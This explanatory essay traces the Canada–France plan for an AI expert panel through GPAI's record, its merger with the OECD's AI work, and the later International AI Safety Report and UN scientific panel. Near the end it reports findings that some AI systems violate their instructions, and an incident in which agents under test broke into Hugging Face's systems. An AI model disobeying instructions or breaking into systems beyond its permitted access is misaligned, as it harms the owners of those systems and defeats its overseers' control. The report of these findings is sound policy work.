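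The switch also slightly changed China's position. China belongs to the G20, which had endorsed principles based on the OECD's in June 2019, so it had already accepted something close to GPAI's values text. That did not make it a likely member, because the founders spoke of "our shared democratic values" and an applicant needed the votes of two-thirds of the council. By 2022 the council could also expel a member that failed to live up to the values, which IPAI's draft declaration had not provided for. GPAI's members therefore faced more consequences over their principles than IPAI's would have, at least on paper, although they promised less about the experts' conclusions.

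Much of the plan for the panel survived. GPAI's founding statement repeats, almost word for word, IPAI's phrase about AI "grounded in human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation, and economic growth." GPAI also kept the working groups, the mix of officials, scientists, companies and civil society, and even the cumbersome name of the expert plenary. It kept the idea of a periodic review as well. The draft declaration had called for one within three years of the launch, and GPAI's ministers approved revised terms after about two and a half.

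### Was the remit narrower?

Kratsios attributed the United States' decision to join to changes in the group's scope, and GPAI's role in policy was indeed "narrower" than the one planned for IPAI. IPAI was meant to guide policy itself, but GPAI's founders assigned "international AI policy leadership" to the OECD and described the partnership's own work as scientific and technical. The 2022 terms were more explicit, requiring GPAI to concentrate on applying AI and implementing the OECD principles "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy".

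The restriction was not firmly established at first. Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*, a report on the June 2020 announcement, said GPAI would draw up guidelines on its four themes. GPAI's *General Introduction*, a slide presentation from November 2020, calls the partnership "project-oriented" but still refers to shaping "the global agenda on the responsible adoption of AI".

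The range of subjects shrank as well. Data, the future of work and responsible AI had been on IPAI's list of themes, and each got a working group. Trust, public acceptance, and laws and justice did not get their own groups, although the responsible AI group could take them up. The fourth group covered innovation and commercialisation. IPAI's sponsors had suggested innovation as a possible field, but commercialisation was new as a standing subject and moved the body further towards promoting the technology. IPAI was also meant to consider geopolitical developments, whereas the 2022 terms rule out work on national defence.

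GPAI could do more kinds of work than IPAI, so "narrower" is a misleading description of its activities. IPAI would mainly have written reports. The OECD expected GPAI's experts to carry out research and pilot projects, and the 2022 terms added tools and datasets. Running projects is a much broader activity than reviewing literature, and a different one, because a project group picks a problem and tries to solve it. Experts with two weeks a year could hardly do both, so projects were likely to displace assessment, even though GPAI still promised it in its papers.

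The policy work continued at the OECD, which planned to use GPAI's findings as evidence for its own policy analysis. The founders had therefore moved IPAI's advisory role into an organisation that already advised on policy. This made little practical difference to Canada, France and the United States, which were all OECD members. India and Singapore were founding members of GPAI but did not belong to the OECD. In IPAI, they would have had a member's say over the policy guidance as well as the research.

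## What did the partnership achieve, and who now does the scientific assessment?

GPAI's clearest success was attracting members. It started with 15 in June 2020 and had 29 four years later, including Argentina, Brazil and Senegal. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), a mostly critical account, calls this an impressive diplomatic achievement at a bad time for international cooperation. Canada and France also stressed the membership in a joint declaration of September 2024, published by the Government of Canada (2024). They mentioned the 29 members and the centres in Montreal and Paris, but no project or policy from the partnership.

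Growth in membership is weak evidence of influence, because joining committed a government to very little. China did not join, and is not among the 29 members listed in Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. Chinese and American companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). GPAI could not give the two main AI powers a shared view of the evidence because only the United States was a member.

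### Small sums and small projects

Ottawa was to pay up to C$10 million of the C$15 million promised to the Montreal centre over five years, and Quebec the rest, according to the Government of Canada's *Le gouvernement du Canada et le gouvernement du Québec annoncent la création*. France funded the Paris centre. Members also paid towards the secretariat at the OECD, and GPAI (2024) put the contribution at €54,000 per member. If all 29 members paid that much each year, the secretariat received about €1.6 million a year from them.

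Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least US$5 million to US$7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. GPAI's total may not have been far below that, since Montreal had about C$3 million a year and Paris had its own budget. The bigger problem was getting money to the experts. Governments find it nearly impossible to fund another government's centre, so members other than Canada and France had no easy way to pay for the working groups. Many had also joined expecting contributions to be small or voluntary, and uncertainty about funding led to high staff turnover.

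The work was also spread thinly. The *About us* page of CEIMIA, the non-profit that runs the Montreal centre, lists 17 ongoing projects and $7 million invested. That averages about $400,000 a project, or less if some of the money went to earlier ones. That much can pay for a pilot or a software tool, but probably not for research on the scale needed to settle a disputed question.

Governments wanted to know how AI was changing employment, and the future of work was one of GPAI's original themes. One project on this theme, the AI@Work Labs Network, connects research labs so that they can share knowledge and plan joint research. Its main result, according to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*, is a 2025 report that maps current work on the subject and explains the network's role. The network was due to add more labs and start joint research in 2026. The OECD says only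 that this work is used as evidence for international discussions, and names no government that has acted on it.

In July 2026 the UN panel addressed the same question in its preliminary report and concluded that current research does not clearly show how AI will affect the labour market. Economies have created new kinds of work in the past, but these jobs were not automatically good or widely available, and people early in their careers may be exposed. This answer is disappointing, but a minister can use it because it shows how little anyone yet knows. GPAI's network may supply research that a later assessment needs.

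Other projects were more practical. One pairs experienced mentors with teams building AI, and opened applications for a third group in 2025. Another helps public institutions share their data, and a third project has connected students on three continents since 2021. The OECD describes the aims of these projects in some detail but says little about their effects.

### Why did it have so little influence?

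There appears to be no official evaluation of GPAI's first four years, so the case against it relies heavily on an account from Brookings. That account clearly favours the OECD and contains historical errors, such as dating the Canadian and French G7 presidencies a year early. It also attributes the change of name to American membership, on the grounds that the Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel. In fact, the new name was in use nine months before the United States joined.

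Brookings is more convincing when it argues that GPAI's mission was confused, since GPAI's own early documents were inconsistent about its role in policy. Many experts joined believing they would help make policy. Several governments, including the United States and some large European countries, insisted that this was a job for officials at bodies like the OECD and the European Commission. They wanted GPAI to produce practical tools for carrying out policy. The experts became frustrated, and the partnership produced few useful results.

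Meanwhile, the OECD's own network of experts, ONE AI, helped produce a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a way to track AI incidents. Experts who wanted their work to have an effect had good reason to work there rather than in GPAI. Some GPAI members also felt they had little say, because the centres in Montreal and Paris organised all the substantive work.

GPAI's members had deliberately kept it out of policymaking, so its defenders can fairly say that its failure to change laws is no surprise. This defence is weaker against the complaint about tools, because the members had asked for those.

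### The merger with the OECD's AI work

The merger followed members' failure to agree on a new host arrangement for the secretariat. The existing agreement, under which the OECD hosted it, was due to end in December 2023. At their summit in New Delhi that year, ministers pledged to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity", according to GPAI (2024), but they extended the OECD arrangement by six months and set up a small working group to find a permanent solution.

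The group said GPAI could either keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or combine with the OECD's AI work and keep its name. GPAI's executive council chose the second option on 7 March 2024. The OECD (2024) announced the merger at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July, with 44 countries taking part: the OECD's 38 members and Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

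The two organisations combined their expert networks, secretariats and the committees through which governments oversaw the work. Members now take part as equals, whether or not they belong to the OECD. This gave India and Singapore a vote on policy work that GPAI's founders had left to the OECD in 2020. It also made membership cheaper for countries outside the OECD, which pay €20,000 a year.

The experts lost the final say over what GPAI publishes. In the merged partnership, the secretariat drafts reports in consultation with experts, and governments must approve them by consensus before publication under GPAI's name. Companies, trade unions and civil society can speak in the plenary, the main decision-making body, but cannot vote. Government approval makes the process a little more like the IPCC's, except that OECD officials write the drafts.

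The expert centres survived, and by then Tokyo had one too. Each has a seat on the steering group, which prepares decisions but does not take them. Their own governments still fund them. They can also run projects outside the partnership's official programme under a separate "associated" brand, and are supporting nine of these in 2026. *In the Spotlight* (Le Peuch, 2025) reports that the centres presented themselves at an OECD meeting in October 2024 as the Network of Centres for International Cooperation on AI.

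The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* now lists 46 countries and the European Union as members. The members still include the United States but not China. The newcomers are Malta and Saudi Arabia. Middle East AI News reported Saudi Arabia's accession in *Saudi Arabia becomes member of OECD-hosted GPAI*. The founders had spoken of "shared democratic values", but Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, so a country's political system no longer seems to decide whether it can join. To join, China would still need the consent of every member, including the United States.

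GPAI's profile remains low. The UN panel's preliminary report lists it among forums for discussing AI, but calls it the "OECD–general purpose AI partnership". The panel probably misread the initials, which many people now use for general-purpose AI.

### Was the American charge of duplication right?

Four years after Lynne Parker complained about duplication, GPAI's members partly agreed with her. They expected the merger to reduce "costs and duplication" and to avoid "two separate but overlapping Secretariats".

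However, the United States was itself partly responsible for the overlap. According to Brookings, the United States supported hosting GPAI at the OECD and suggested basing it on the OECD's principles. This left two networks of experts working on how to apply the same principles. But none of the OECD products that Brookings lists is a regular assessment of the science, and governments later turned to other bodies for one.

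### The International AI Safety Report

One of these bodies came out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the attending governments commissioned a series of reports on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Patriquin (2020) reported in *Canadian, Quebec governments to collaborate on ‘responsible development’ of AI* that GPAI's Montreal centre would draw on Bengio's input. This personal link does not show that GPAI led to the reports.

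The International AI Safety Report series reviews evidence on what AI systems can do, the risks they pose and how well safeguards work. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and had full discretion over its content, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026). Advisers nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union, one each, gave "technical feedback only". The report does not endorse any particular policy.

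China was among the countries that nominated an adviser. Bengio confirmed that the United States, which had backed the first edition in 2025, declined to back the second. The experts published it anyway, since they did not need any government's approval.

### The United Nations panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has a broader remit. The UN's *FAQ* traces it to the UN's advisory body on AI, which proposed a scientific panel in 2024, and to the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted that September. The *FAQ* does not mention the Canada-France proposal. It calls the panel the first global scientific body devoted to AI and says it fills a gap that no existing body addresses. This is somewhat overstated, since the Safety Report already existed, but it suggests that the UN did not think GPAI was providing the scientific assessment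 needed.

The General Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the United States cast the only vote against a separate resolution that day, on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel. The Secretary-General chose 40 and submitted the list to the Assembly.

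The United States then asked for a recorded vote. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" new technologies, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

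The panel has no regulatory power, so the second complaint was misplaced, as was Parker's fear of a heavy-handed IPAI. Whether the UN is the right home for such work is a more open question. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine's delegate objected to a Russian nominee with close links to a state-owned bank. Canada and the European Union joined a statement welcoming the panel.

The members first met on 3 March 2026, elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and published a preliminary report on 1 July. They found that developers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that some systems already violate their instructions. They also found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. The panel said it could not yet draw firm conclusions on other questions.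 For example, AI makes some tasks faster, but researchers cannot say with confidence whether this will raise productivity across whole economies.

The work went quickly, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. But the process was less thorough than the IPCC's, because wider consultation with outside experts was to come later.

### How close are they to the original plan?

The table compares the 2018 Canadian-French plan, including details the two governments added in 2019, with the bodies that now assess the science.

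| | IPAI plan | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Analyse AI and guide its responsible adoption | Assess evidence on general-purpose AI and its risks | Assess evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, except military ones |
| Independence from governments | Independent work, but with government experts in the group | Experts control the content; government nominees advise | Members serve in a personal capacity; no government approves the findings |
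| Membership | Governments that accept ten values, with experts from several sectors | Over 100 experts, with advisers from 29 countries and three organisations | 40 experts from all UN regions, with at most two of any nationality |
| Regularity | Reports on request, and one a year | Editions in 2025 and 2026, with updates between them | One report a year, with briefs as needed |

The UN panel and the Safety Report have narrower mandates than IPAI would have had, because neither is meant to promote AI or advise governments on policy. This makes them more like the IPCC than IPAI would have been, although IPAI was named after it. The UN panel covers nearly as many subjects as IPAI would have, including employment, human rights and culture, while the Safety Report concentrates on risks and safeguards.

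Governments disagreed most about independence when they negotiated the UN panel. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the argument in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel, and richer countries firmly opposed this. They largely won, so the experts are freer than IPAI's would probably have been. But governments can also ignore the panel's findings more easily, because they have neither approved them nor promised to act on them.

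Independence from companies is harder to secure. Everyone agreed on the aim, but according to Oweke, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Members must disclose such interests. IPAI would have gone further in involving industry by giving it seats on the steering committee.

The UN panel differs from the original plan most in its membership. The plan's ten values would probably have kept China out, whereas the UN panel includes two Chinese members, a Russian, an Iranian and two Americans, even though the US government voted against it. This mix makes it harder for any major power to dismiss the findings as the work of a rival bloc, although the United States has still objected to the panel.

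All three designs provide for much more frequent reports than the IPCC's, and the newer bodies also publish between their main reports. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), on technical safeguards and risk management, came out less than three months before the report's second edition. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief on 21 September 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel warned that stopping this incident did not mean people could reliably control such agents.

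A brief that appears within months of an incident is more useful to governments than one that takes years, but Oweke notes that these briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.
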